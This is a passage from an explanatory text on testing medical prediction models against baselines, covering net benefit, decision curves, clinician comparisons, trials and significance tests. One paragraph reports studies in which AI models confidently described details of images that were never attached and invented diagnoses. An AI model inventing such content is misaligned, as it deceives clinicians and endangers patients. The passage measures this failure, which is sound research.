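Commentators disagree about what the high scores without images imply. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, treats them as evidence that the models fall well short of general intelligence. The essay *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) argues that they reveal a fault in the benchmarks but don't show how well the models can see. The essay's argument is stronger, because a student who can answer an exam question without its diagram may still be able to read the diagram. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. The swap tests are more informative about the models, and they lead to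 different conclusions about GPT-5 and LLaVA-Med.

Results on newer models also show that the benchmark matters. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations in China, adding the patients' images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points and in some cases nearly doubled them. Medical models gained little from the images.

The essay also predicts that benchmarks will get worse at testing vision as language models learn more, because the models will be able to answer more questions from the text alone. *PathoJev* (2026), which introduces models for reading tissue slides, offers some support. On the PathVQA benchmark, its 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models scored almost the same with images, 94.6% and 95.1%. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. But Gemini 3 Pro did worse without images than the older Gemini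 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks in the earlier table, so the trend isn't universal.

A benchmark can avoid the problem by using each piece of text twice, as *PathoJev* does with statements that are true of one patient's slide and false of another's. The wording is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to predict the answer. A text-only control had an AUROC of 0.511 on these pairs, close to chance, while the two models reached about 0.73 with the slides.

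In a hospital, an image can also go missing by accident, such as when an upload fails. A model should then request it. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images that they had not attached, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence was added, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports a lower figure from another study, in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases. The two studies counted different things, since a model can describe an imaginary scan without diagnosing a disease. Accuracy can't reveal this failure, because an invented description sometimes leads to the right answer. Researchers who run a test without images should therefore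 also report how often the model flagged that they were missing.

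## Treating everyone, treating no one, and the clinician as comparison

Doctors use predicted risks to decide whom to treat, where "treating" covers any action, including a biopsy or extra monitoring. Without a model, they could treat everyone or treat no one, and these two policies are the trivial baselines for decisions. A model is worth using only if acting on its predictions does more good than either policy.

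To compare a model with treating everyone or treating no one, researchers have to weigh the good of treating an ill person against the harm of treating a healthy one. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin get this weight from the threshold probability, *t*, which is the lowest risk at which a patient or doctor would choose treatment. At that risk, the expected good and harm of treatment are equal. If treating an ill person does an amount of good *B* and treating a healthy person does an amount of harm *H*, then *t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *H*, so *H* / *B* = *t* / (1 − *t*). For someone who would choose a biopsy only at a cancer risk of 10% or more, an unneeded biopsy does one ninth as much harm as a needed one does good.

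Net benefit subtracts the false positives, weighted in this way, from the true positives. With *n* patients, it is

net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

A net benefit of 0.01 is as good as finding one ill person in every 100 patients without any false alarms. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce, who multiplied true positives by a profit and false positives by a loss. Dividing by the profit leaves only the ratio of loss to profit, so nobody has to value either one separately.

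### The two policies at the clinic

Treating no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is 0 at every threshold. Treating everyone makes every ill person a true positive and every healthy person a false one. With prevalence *p*, its net benefit is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which simplifies to (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*). This is positive when the threshold is below the prevalence and negative when it is above.

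The clinic's model has 120 true positives and 980 false positives among 10,000 patients. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 patients.

| Threshold | Treat no one | Treat everyone | The clinic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 151 | 115 |
| 1% | 0 | 101 | 110 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 0 | −316 | 68 |
| 10% | 0 | −889 | 11 |
| 15% | 0 | −1,529 | −53 |

The model beats both policies only for thresholds between about 0.9% and 10.9%. Below that range treating everyone is better, and above it treating no one is better.

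These limits are the risks of illness among unflagged and flagged patients. Compared with treating everyone, the model changes care only for the 8,900 unflagged patients, who go untreated. Of these, 80 (0.9%) are ill, so leaving them untreated is right only if the threshold is above 0.9%. Compared with treating no one, the model changes care only for the 1,100 flagged patients, who are treated. Of these, 120 (10.9%) are ill, so treating them is right only if the threshold is below 10.9%.

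A reader can therefore find the useful range of any yes-or-no model from its positive and negative predictive values. For example, of the people the random forest predicted would respond to a Mediterranean diet, 52% did, compared with 28% of the others. The model therefore beats treating everyone and treating no one for thresholds between 28% and 52%. A doctor who would offer the diet at a 25% chance of success should offer it to everyone.

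Comparing a model's accuracy with that of a program that flags nobody amounts to assuming that doctors would act only on a risk of at least 50%. At that threshold, *t* / (1 − *t*) in the formula is 1, so net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. This equals the model's accuracy minus the program's, which is −8.6 percentage points at the clinic.

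### Decision curves and wrong risks

The clinic's model gives only yes-or-no answers here, so its counts are the same at every threshold. A model that predicts risks flags everyone whose risk is at least *t*, so its counts change with the threshold. Researchers plot the resulting net benefit against *t*, next to the lines for treating everyone and treating no one, and call the plot a decision curve. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, so readers can often calculate a point on the curve from a paper that doesn't report net benefit.

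If a model's predicted risks are correct, it can't do worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Treating a person whose risk is *r* adds (*r* − *t*) / (1 − *t*) to the expected number of net true positives. This is positive only when *r* is above the threshold *t*, and the model selects exactly those people. If a model does worse than either policy, its risks are wrong for those patients, or the result is due to chance.

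AUROC doesn't detect such errors. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had an AUROC of 0.67 and the other 0.61, but some of the first model's predicted risks were inaccurate. Doctors act on the predicted risks, so the AUROCs aren't enough to decide which model they should use.

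### The best AUROC and no net benefit

This happened to the best-ranking model in *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models* (Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the PERICARE study, which tested predictions of death, heart attack, stroke and other serious cardiac events within 30 days of noncardiac surgery. The researchers trained ten models on 707 patients at one Istanbul hospital and tested them unchanged on 378 patients at another, where 38 patients (10.1%) had such an event. They also tested three scores that doctors already use. The strongest, AUB-HAS2, combines a few facts such as age, anemia and whether the surgery is an emergency.

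Erdoğan and colleagues calculated net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15%, a range in which doctors might consider closer monitoring or more tests. The table shows five of the models and two of the scores. The values for treating everyone come from the formula above.

| Policy | AUROC | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.001 | −0.058 |
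| Naive Bayes | 0.738 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.707 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Random forest | 0.701 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| XGBoost | 0.697 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Histogram gradient boosting | 0.694 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| AUB-HAS2 | 0.690 | 0.043 | 0.005 | −0.003 |
| Revised Cardiac Risk Index | 0.583 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0 |

Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each input as independent evidence, had the highest AUROC but no net benefit at risk thresholds of 10% or 15%. It never predicted a risk above 7.2%, so at those thresholds it flagged nobody, which is the same as treating no one. Only 3.8% of patients at the training hospital had an event, and the model predicted about half as many events at the second hospital as occurred. Its ranking of patients was still informative, and if the hospital had corrected the risks upward, some patients would have crossed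 the 10% threshold. Erdoğan and colleagues recommend such a local correction before anyone uses the models.

The results in the 5% column look good only because the paper's table leaves out the policy of treating everyone. That policy has a net benefit of 0.053, which is higher than that of nine of the ten models and all three scores. Every model underestimated the risk at the second hospital, so relying on most of them would probably leave untreated many patients whose real risk was above 5%.

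At a 5% threshold, naive Bayes has a net benefit 0.015 higher than treating everyone. A true positive is worth 19 false positives at that threshold, so the gain is equivalent to sparing 28 of every 100 patients an unneeded intervention without missing any more events. That would matter to a hospital, but the estimate is based on 38 events. In the same patients, naive Bayes had a higher AUROC than AUB-HAS2, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.235).

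### Sepsis alarms at an unseen hospital

Net benefit assumes one decision per patient, but an alarm in intensive care can go off at any hour, and its value depends on the timing. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, a competition that took timing into account. Teams wrote programs to predict sepsis every hour from up to 40 vital signs, laboratory results and other facts. They trained the programs on 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, A and B. The organizers then tested the programs on other patients from A and B and on patients from a third system, C, whose data no team had seen.

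The organizers gave each hourly prediction a number of points:

- For a patient who developed sepsis, an alarm earned points from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after it, with the most points at 6 hours before. An earlier alarm cost a little.
- Staying silent about such a patient cost points from 6 hours before onset, and the penalty grew with time.
- For a patient who did not develop sepsis, each alarm cost a little, and silence earned and cost nothing.

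They then added up the points and rescaled the total:

utility = (program's total − silent program's total) / (perfect program's total − silent program's total).

This is a skill score with treating no one as its baseline, so a program that never raises an alarm scores 0.

*Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) lists the scores of all 88 programs that ran successfully. The table shows the top five and a simple regression model that the organizers supplied as an example.

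| Program | Hospital system A | Hospital system B | Hospital system C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2nd place | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3rd place | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| 4th place | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5th place | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |
| Organizers' example | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 |
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At hospital system C, all of the top five programs scored below zero, which is the score of a program that never raises an alarm. The programs from three teams that tied for 71st place with a score of exactly zero would have beaten the winner there. Only about a dozen of the 88 programs scored above zero at C, including the organizers' example, which came 54th in PhysioNet's official ranking.

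Wolfrath and colleagues report that the winning team had reached an AUROC of 0.868 in cross-validation on the training data, and they attribute the collapse to overfitting and recommend simpler models. The organizers' results suggest that poorly placed alarm thresholds were at least part of the problem. A program can rank patients reasonably well at a new hospital and still raise far too many alarms there. Programs with higher AUROCs at A or B usually had higher AUROCs at C too, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. But at C, a program's AUROC was almost unrelated to its utility (a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.79 at A and 0.84 at B).

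A later experiment by Reyna and Clifford fits this explanation. They combined the programs by vote and, for hospital system C, raised an alarm only if all but one of the selected programs agreed. The combined program outscored the individual ones at C. But Reyna and Clifford warn that C's patients and practices may have been so different that no program trained only on A and B could have been expected to work there.

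### Objections to net benefit

Critics often complain that researchers can choose the threshold that suits their model. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, a 2026 paper on bleeding after tonsil removal, reports net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The researchers chose these values because they are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below a risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable.

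Treating everyone has a negative net benefit when the threshold is above the prevalence, so at the usual bleeding rates this choice of threshold rules out one of the two baselines before the comparison starts. One intervention the researchers have in mind is closer surveillance, which does little harm and might be worth offering at a risk below 5%. The threshold should depend on the harms and benefits of the intervention, not on how common the outcome is.

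Defenders of net benefit reply that a decision curve covers a range of thresholds. If one policy is best at every threshold that reasonable doctors and patients would choose, they don't need to agree on a single value. This works well when the range is narrow. For the ovarian tumor model ADNEX, clinicians' thresholds ran from 5% to 40%, and a model could easily be the best policy at one end of that range but not at the other. The curve then can't identify a single best policy, but it does show which disagreement about harms the choice depends on. Researchers should still choose the range before they see the results.

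A related worry is that nobody can measure the profit and loss in Peirce's formula. Vickers and Elkin need only their ratio, which they assume can be inferred from a person's threshold. The threshold is easier to ask about than the value of a life or the harm of a biopsy, but people may give inconsistent answers, and a patient and a surgeon may disagree.

Missed cases lower net benefit even though its formula includes neither false negatives nor true negatives, because each missed case is one fewer true positive. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) proposes an "overall net benefit" that also counts the people left untreated. For a given group of patients and a given threshold, this changes the scale but not which policy has the highest net benefit.

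Net benefit values are small and hard to interpret. A perfect model at the clinic would have a net benefit of only 0.02, because 2% of patients are ill. It helps to multiply the values by 10,000, or to convert the difference between two policies into the number of unneeded interventions avoided. Because net benefit depends on prevalence, readers can use it to compare the policies a hospital is choosing between, but not to find the better of two models tested at different hospitals.

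More seriously, the formula leaves out the burden of using the model. At a threshold of 10%, the clinic's model has a net benefit of 11 per 10,000 patients, or one true positive for every 900 people. If the model needed a blood test whose harm to each patient was more than 1/900 of the benefit of finding a case, treating no one would be better. Researchers can subtract this burden if they can estimate it. Even a small burden can reverse the result at thresholds near the end of a model's useful range.

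### Clinicians as the baseline

At most hospitals, the real alternative to a model is a doctor who treats some patients and not others. Researchers can calculate the net benefit of doctors' decisions in the same way. Suppose a doctor at the clinic has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, giving 140 true positives and 1,470 false positives. The doctor flags 510 more people than the model, including 20 more who are ill (3.9% of the extra flags). The doctor is the better choice at thresholds below 3.9%, and the model is better above it. A paper that reported only accuracy (89.4% for the model and 84.7% for the doctor) would not show that the better choice depends on the threshold.

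The result also depends on who the doctors are, what they know about the patient and which tools they may use. For example, in the chest X-ray benchmark where a text-only model beat the human readers, the readers were still in training. A doctor who reads a written case can't examine the patient or wait a day to see what changes.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, is one of the best-known comparisons of AI systems with doctors. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system could then ask questions and order tests, and a language model with access to the full case supplied the answers. A second language model judged whether the final diagnosis was close enough to the published one that treatment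 would be largely the same.

The doctors were 21 generalists from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience, 17 of them in primary care. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, spent about 12 minutes on each, and gave the right diagnosis 19.9% of the time. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, which has one language model play a panel of five doctors, correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of all 304 cases. The company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), describes this rate as "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians.

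Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the study denied the doctors resources that define modern practice, such as textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues had told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources because the cases are available online and a search could have turned up the answer. Another reason was that some search engines show AI-generated summaries, so the study might have measured another AI system instead of the doctors.

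The reasons justify keeping doctors away from the published cases, but not from every reference work. Doctors could consult an offline textbook, or a colleague who hasn't read the case, without seeing the published answers. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors normally use such help and refer complex cases to specialists. They call their measure of doctors' performance a first approximation, and they ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team.

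The number of doctors matters less than these conditions. The 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses, and the best of them was right 41% of the time, so testing more generalists in the same way would probably not close the gap. The 19.9% is a fair estimate of how often unaided generalists correctly diagnose famously hard cases in a text chat, but a poor estimate of how often a hospital would.

The same paper contains a much stronger baseline. OpenAI's o3, the language model inside the best version of MAI-DxO, was right 78.6% of the time with a short, plain prompt.

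| Diagnostician | Accuracy | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists without outside help | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO's best version is about 66 percentage points more accurate than the doctors, but only about 7 points more accurate than o3 alone. Most of the panel's value comes from reaching similar accuracy with far cheaper tests. The doctors are the relevant baseline for whether AI can diagnose difficult cases, while someone deciding whether to buy MAI-DxO needs the comparison with o3.

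Neither comparison lets us calculate net benefit. None of the patients in the 304 cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false positives. A system that finds a rare disease in most of these patients might also suspect one in many people with a cold.

The most likely way to use a model is to give its output to a doctor, and the relevant baseline for that use is the same doctor without the model. The heart sound experiment measured this baseline by asking half of its participants for their own answer first. Even a fair comparison that tests the model and the doctor separately can't show how much the model's help changes the doctor's accuracy.

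### Usual care in a randomized trial

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients, doctors or wards by chance to care with the model or to usual care, then compare what happens to the patients. Usual care is the hardest baseline to beat because doctors in that group can examine patients, look things up, ask colleagues and change their minds the next day. Tests on old records or written cases leave these things out.

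The model's benefit also depends on how much it changes patients' care. Suppose the clinic's doctors would have found 90 of the model's 120 true positives in time anyway, leaving 30 new cases. If doctors act on half of those alarms, 15 patients get earlier treatment. If earlier treatment prevents serious harm in one patient out of five, a model with 60% sensitivity prevents serious harm to three of every 10,000 patients, before counting any harm to the 980 people with false alarms.

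The early Epic sepsis model could lose nearly all its apparent value at the first of these steps, because it ranked patients no better than chance before doctors started planning treatment. In a trial, patients in the usual-care group would get the same treatment at the same time without the model.

A trial also doesn't require choosing a threshold for the analysis. If false alarms lead to unneeded biopsies or distract nurses from other patients, the harm shows up in the outcomes, as long as the researchers measure them. But detecting a small difference takes a very large trial. If 40 of the clinic's 10,000 patients would be seriously harmed under usual care and 37 with the model, a trial would need roughly 670,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore often measure something more common than death or serious harm, such as time to treatment,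 which is a weaker guide to whether patients benefit.

Usual care can also be an easy baseline if the care is poor. A hospital with a good sepsis protocol can't assume it would gain as much from a model as a hospital without a protocol did. Beating usual care doesn't prove that the model was necessary either. To find out whether a plain blood pressure alarm would do as well as the Hypotension Prediction Index, for example, a trial would need a third group of patients, whose doctors get the plain alarm.

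## Testing whether a model beats its baseline, and reporting it

A model can outscore its baseline by luck, especially in a small test. Suppose researchers test a model on 60 patients, of whom 42 (70%) are healthy and 18 are ill. The model classifies 47 of them correctly, or 78.3%. A baseline that always predicts "healthy" gets 42 right, so the model leads by five patients.

The usual check compares the model's accuracy with the no-information rate, which is another name for the accuracy of the majority-class baseline. Researchers calculate how often a predictor with a true accuracy of 70% would get at least 47 of 60 patients right. The binomial distribution gives

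*P* = sum of C(60, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(60 − *k*) for *k* = 47 to 60 = 0.10,

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patients out of 60. A predictor no better than the baseline would therefore do this well in one test out of ten. Researchers usually call a result significant only if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. The p-value would be 0.057 for 48 correct answers and 0.029 for 49, so the model needed 49.

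A model whose true accuracy is 78.3% would reach 49 in only about a third of such tests. The researchers would need around 180 patients for an 80% chance of a significant result.

This test treats the 70% as a known constant and ignores which patients the model got right. A paired test compares the two predictors patient by patient. As with the clinic's model, the two differ only on the patients the model flags. If the model is no more accurate than the baseline, each flag is at best as likely to be right as wrong, like a coin toss. The same 47 correct answers can then be strong or weak evidence:

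| Patients flagged | Flags that are right | Flags that are wrong | Total correct | p-value of the paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 47 of 60 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 9 | 4 | 47 of 60 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 47 of 60 | 0.21 |

A reader can run this test on the prediabetes study because Woodman gives full confusion matrices for the random forest and the majority-class baseline. Of the forest's 126 flags, 65 were correct. Tossing a fair coin 126 times would give at least 65 heads 39% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the forest is more accurate than predicting that nobody responds.

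### Shuffling outcomes and resampling patients

A permutation test works for any measure, including AUROC and F1. Researchers keep the model's predictions, shuffle the true outcomes among the patients and recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. If they used the same patients to train the model or choose its settings, they have to repeat those steps after every shuffle.

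The model flagged 13 of the 60 patients, and nine of them were ill. With shuffling, the 13 include 3.9 ill patients on average, and nine or more only about once in 900 shuffles. This gives a p-value of 0.001, compared with 0.13 for the same model against the majority-class baseline.

Both results are correct. The model's predictions are clearly related to the disease, but the test hasn't shown that they are more accurate than calling everyone healthy. Shuffling compares the model with a program that flags 13 people at random, which classifies 61% of patients correctly on average, compared with 70% for calling everyone healthy. A paper that reports only the permutation test has therefore used the easier baseline.

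To compare two trained models, researchers can swap the models' predictions for a random half of the patients and recalculate the difference in scores.

Researchers can use a paired bootstrap to estimate how large the difference is, which a p-value doesn't show. They draw 60 patients at random from the 60, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They score both predictors on the drawn patients, record the difference and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about −3 to +20 percentage points for the model with 13 flags.

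Resampling has to draw whole patients, not individual records. Suppose a test has 100 patients with 50 records each, and the difference between the two predictors' errors is correlated at 0.5 across records from the same patient. The 5,000 records then contain as much information as about 196 independent ones (5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5)). Drawing records separately would make the confidence interval about five times too narrow. The risk is greatest when each patient has many records, as in the Mannheim questionnaires, where 539 patients supplied 281,952 answers.

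### Why a t-test on cross-validation folds goes wrong

Researchers with too few patients for a separate test set often use cross-validation. They split the patients into, say, ten groups, called folds, and in each round train on nine and test on the remaining one. This produces ten differences between the model's score and the baseline's, and many researchers then apply a paired t-test to them.

The t-test assumes that the ten differences are independent, but any two of the training sets share eight ninths of their patients. Each test fold is also part of the training data in the other nine rounds. A few unusual patients can therefore push most of the differences in the same direction, and the t-test treats this agreement as independent evidence.

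Let *r* be the correlation between the differences from any two folds, *v* the variance of each difference and *K* the number of folds. The true variance of the average difference is *v*(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*, while the t-test's estimate is, on average, *v*(1 − *r*) / *K*. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 1.9 / 0.9 ≈ 2.1 times the estimate, which raises the test's false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 15%.

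Repeating the cross-validation makes the scores more stable but the t-test less reliable. Thirty repetitions of tenfold cross-validation give 300 differences from the same patients. If the correlation between differences stays at 0.1, the true variance of the mean difference is 34 times the t-test's estimate, and about 74% of comparisons between equally good models come out as significant.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured similar false-positive rates in simulations. They made two copies of a dataset and shuffled the same share of labels in each, picking the labels independently for each copy. Models trained on the two copies should perform equally well, so a valid test finds a difference at most 5% of the time. Across 420 scenarios, the paired t-test found a difference 19% of the time with ten folds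 and 77% with 30 repetitions.

Zeng and colleagues also searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies that had used cross-validation to compare models. Of the 210 that described a test on the folds clearly enough to check, 204 (97%) had treated the folds as independent. The share was no lower in journals with strict policies or in studies that had published their code. Zeng and colleagues admit to the same mistake in their own earlier work. They don't conclude that 97% of the findings are false. A large difference would remain significant under a valid test.

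A common remedy, the corrected resampled t-test, assumes that the correlation equals the share of patients in each test fold. It needs no extra computation. However, it produced too many false positives in 44% of the scenarios with ten folds, though not when the data were simulated a second way.

Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the patients randomly into two halves, cross-validating within each half, and repeating the process with new splits. The two halves have no patients in common, so researchers can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. The method controlled false positives reliably, but each model trains on less than half the data, which could favor a simple baseline over a model that needs many patients.

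A separate test set avoids the problem, because the training data stay fixed and each patient counts once. But with few patients, the result can depend heavily on which of them end up in the test set.

### How many claimed wins in medical imaging could be luck

Many papers report no significance test. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. The sample included 126 papers on image classification and 221 on segmentation, which means outlining structures such as organs or tumors. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed the others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was significant.

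Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that each claimed win was false, meaning that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. For classification, this probability depends on how many images only the first method got right and how many only the second did. Papers rarely report those counts, but readers can calculate them from the two accuracies, the test set's size and the share of images that both methods got right. Papers rarely report that share either, so the researchers estimated it by running five standard networks on 12 other medical tasks, where the median share was 67%.

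Suppose two methods score 75% and 74% on 500 images, and both classify the same 335 (67%) correctly. Only the first method is correct on another 40 images, and only the second on another 35. With no prior preference for either method, the probability that the second is at least as good is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, it falls to about 5%. The 500 images and the one-point lead match the medians for the classification papers.

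| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Papers with enough detail for the estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The percentages in the last two rows apply only to the 174 of 347 papers that gave enough detail. They also depend on how much the methods are assumed to agree. If the two methods in the example were both right on the same 73% of the images, the probability of a false claim would be about 10% instead of 28%. New methods are often variants of older ones and may agree with them more than the five networks agreed with each other. Christodoulou and colleagues tried higher and lower levels of agreement and reached the same overall conclusion.

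Most of the classification papers exceeded the 5% limit that researchers normally set for the probability of a false claim, although a claim with a 30% probability of being false is still more likely true than false. The calculation also doesn't account for how well the competing method was tuned. If that method was poorly tuned, a larger test set would only make the misleading win more certain.

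### No difference shown, or shown to be equal

The 60-patient test showed neither that the model was more accurate than always predicting "healthy" nor that the two were equally accurate. The confidence interval runs from −3 to +20 points, which is consistent with a small loss, no difference or a very large gain. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a wide interval around a non-significant result may mean only that the study was too small. For the same reason, the non-significant difference between naive Bayes and AUB-HAS2 in the PERICARE study doesn't show that they perform equally well.

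To show that two predictors are equally good, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. If the limit is two percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie between −2 and +2. Researchers conventionally use a 90% interval, because this amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%. If the claim is only that a cheaper model is not meaningfully worse, only the lower end of the interval has to be above −2.

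Showing that two models are equally accurate, within a small margin, usually takes far more patients than people expect. Suppose two models have the same accuracy, but for 10% of patients one is right and the other is wrong. A study would need about 2,100 patients for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are within two percentage points of each other. A developer who argues that a tool is worth having at equal accuracy needs such a study, and so does a critic who says that a complex model is no better than a regression.

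### A procedure, applied to a sepsis alarm

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that warns of sepsis on its general wards. The researchers could compare it with baselines in five steps:

1. Fix the use and the prevalence. The alarm sounds at most once per stay, before anyone has ordered antibiotics or a blood culture, and a doctor then examines the patient. The hospital's doctors accept up to 19 unneeded examinations per case found, which means a threshold of 5%. Sepsis develops in 4% of stays, so the researchers test on consecutive admissions, not on a balanced sample.
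2. Name the baselines in a dated protocol, along with the main measure and the smallest gain that matters. The baselines are examining no one, examining everyone, the early warning score that nurses already calculate, and a logistic regression. The measure is net benefit, and the smallest gain that matters is 10 per 10,000 patients.
3. Give the regression the same data, split and tuning as the model. Both use the same measurements and the same training patients, and the researchers try equally many settings for each. The early warning score keeps its own inputs and cutoff, because it represents current practice.
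4. Score every subgroup named in the protocol, such as each ward and age band, against baselines calculated for that subgroup.
5. Publish the full confusion matrix for every baseline, and count the patients on whom the model and each baseline disagree.

The invented results below are for 10,000 patients, 400 of whom developed sepsis.

| Policy | Cases found | False alarms | Missed cases | True negatives | Net benefit per 10,000 |
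|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | 260 | 1,200 | 140 | 8,400 | 197 |
| Logistic regression | 250 | 1,250 | 150 | 8,350 | 184 |
| Early warning score | 220 | 1,440 | 180 | 8,160 | 144 |
| Examine no one | 0 | 0 | 400 | 9,600 | 0 |
| Examine everyone | 400 | 9,600 | 0 | 0 | −105 |

The model's net benefit is 53 higher than the early warning score's. Suppose the model found 80 cases that the score missed, and missed 40 that the score found. Suppose also that 600 false alarms came only from the model and 840 only from the score. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is then about 31 to 74, so the model is clearly better than current practice.

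The model's lead over the regression is only 13. If the model found 40 cases that the regression missed, and the regression found 30 that the model missed, with 350 false alarms raised only by the model and 400 only by the regression, the interval for that lead runs from about −4 to +29. The study has shown neither that the model is better nor that the two are within 10 of each other. Because the paper included the regression, the hospital can see that it has good reason to replace its early warning score, but not yet a good reason to prefer the complex model to the regression.

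The confusion matrices alone aren't enough to calculate these intervals. The lead of 13 would have been much more certain if the model and the regression had found almost the same cases and raised almost the same false alarms. The fifth step therefore includes the disagreements, counted separately for patients with and without sepsis.

A model that beats its baseline overall can still do worse than it in a subgroup. Suppose the hospital's cancer ward has 1,000 of the patients and 100 of the cases, and the model finds 60 of these cases with 200 false alarms. At the 5% threshold, its net benefit on that ward is about 49 per 1,000 patients, compared with 53 for examining everyone. Of the 740 patients it left unflagged, 40 (5.4%) had sepsis, which is above the doctors' 5% threshold. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but these figures don't justify using the alarm to decide which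 patients on that ward to leave unexamined.

### What guidelines and regulators ask about comparators

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Several items help readers judge a baseline. Under the checklist, researchers should refer to existing models, describe tuning separately for each modeling approach, explain how they chose thresholds, and say where to find the protocol or that there is none. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

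The checklist covers measures for comparing several models only "if relevant", and it doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. A paper can therefore follow every item without comparing its model with anything.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of such studies and their risk of bias. Before assessing a study, users define the comparator model along with the patients, outcome and setting. But none of the 34 questions that follow is about whether the researchers chose a suitable comparator or tuned it properly.

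Some of the questions would still catch problems described earlier. One is whether the researchers evaluated the model on data that had not been corrected for imbalance, which the premature birth studies would fail. Another is whether the model's inputs are available when doctors would use it, which the gastrectomy model would fail because its inputs include the length of hospital stay.

Van Calster and colleagues consider four things essential to report. These are AUROC, a calibration plot (predicted risks against observed frequencies), a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Decision curves compare the model with treating everyone and treating no one, so theirs is the only one of the three guidelines whose recommended results include trivial baselines. None of the four is a comparison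 with a regression, an existing score or a doctor.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) route for medical devices requires a company to compare its device with one already legally on the market and show that the two are substantially equivalent. Equivalence doesn't show that either device beats a simple rule, and a hospital may not have been using the older one anyway.

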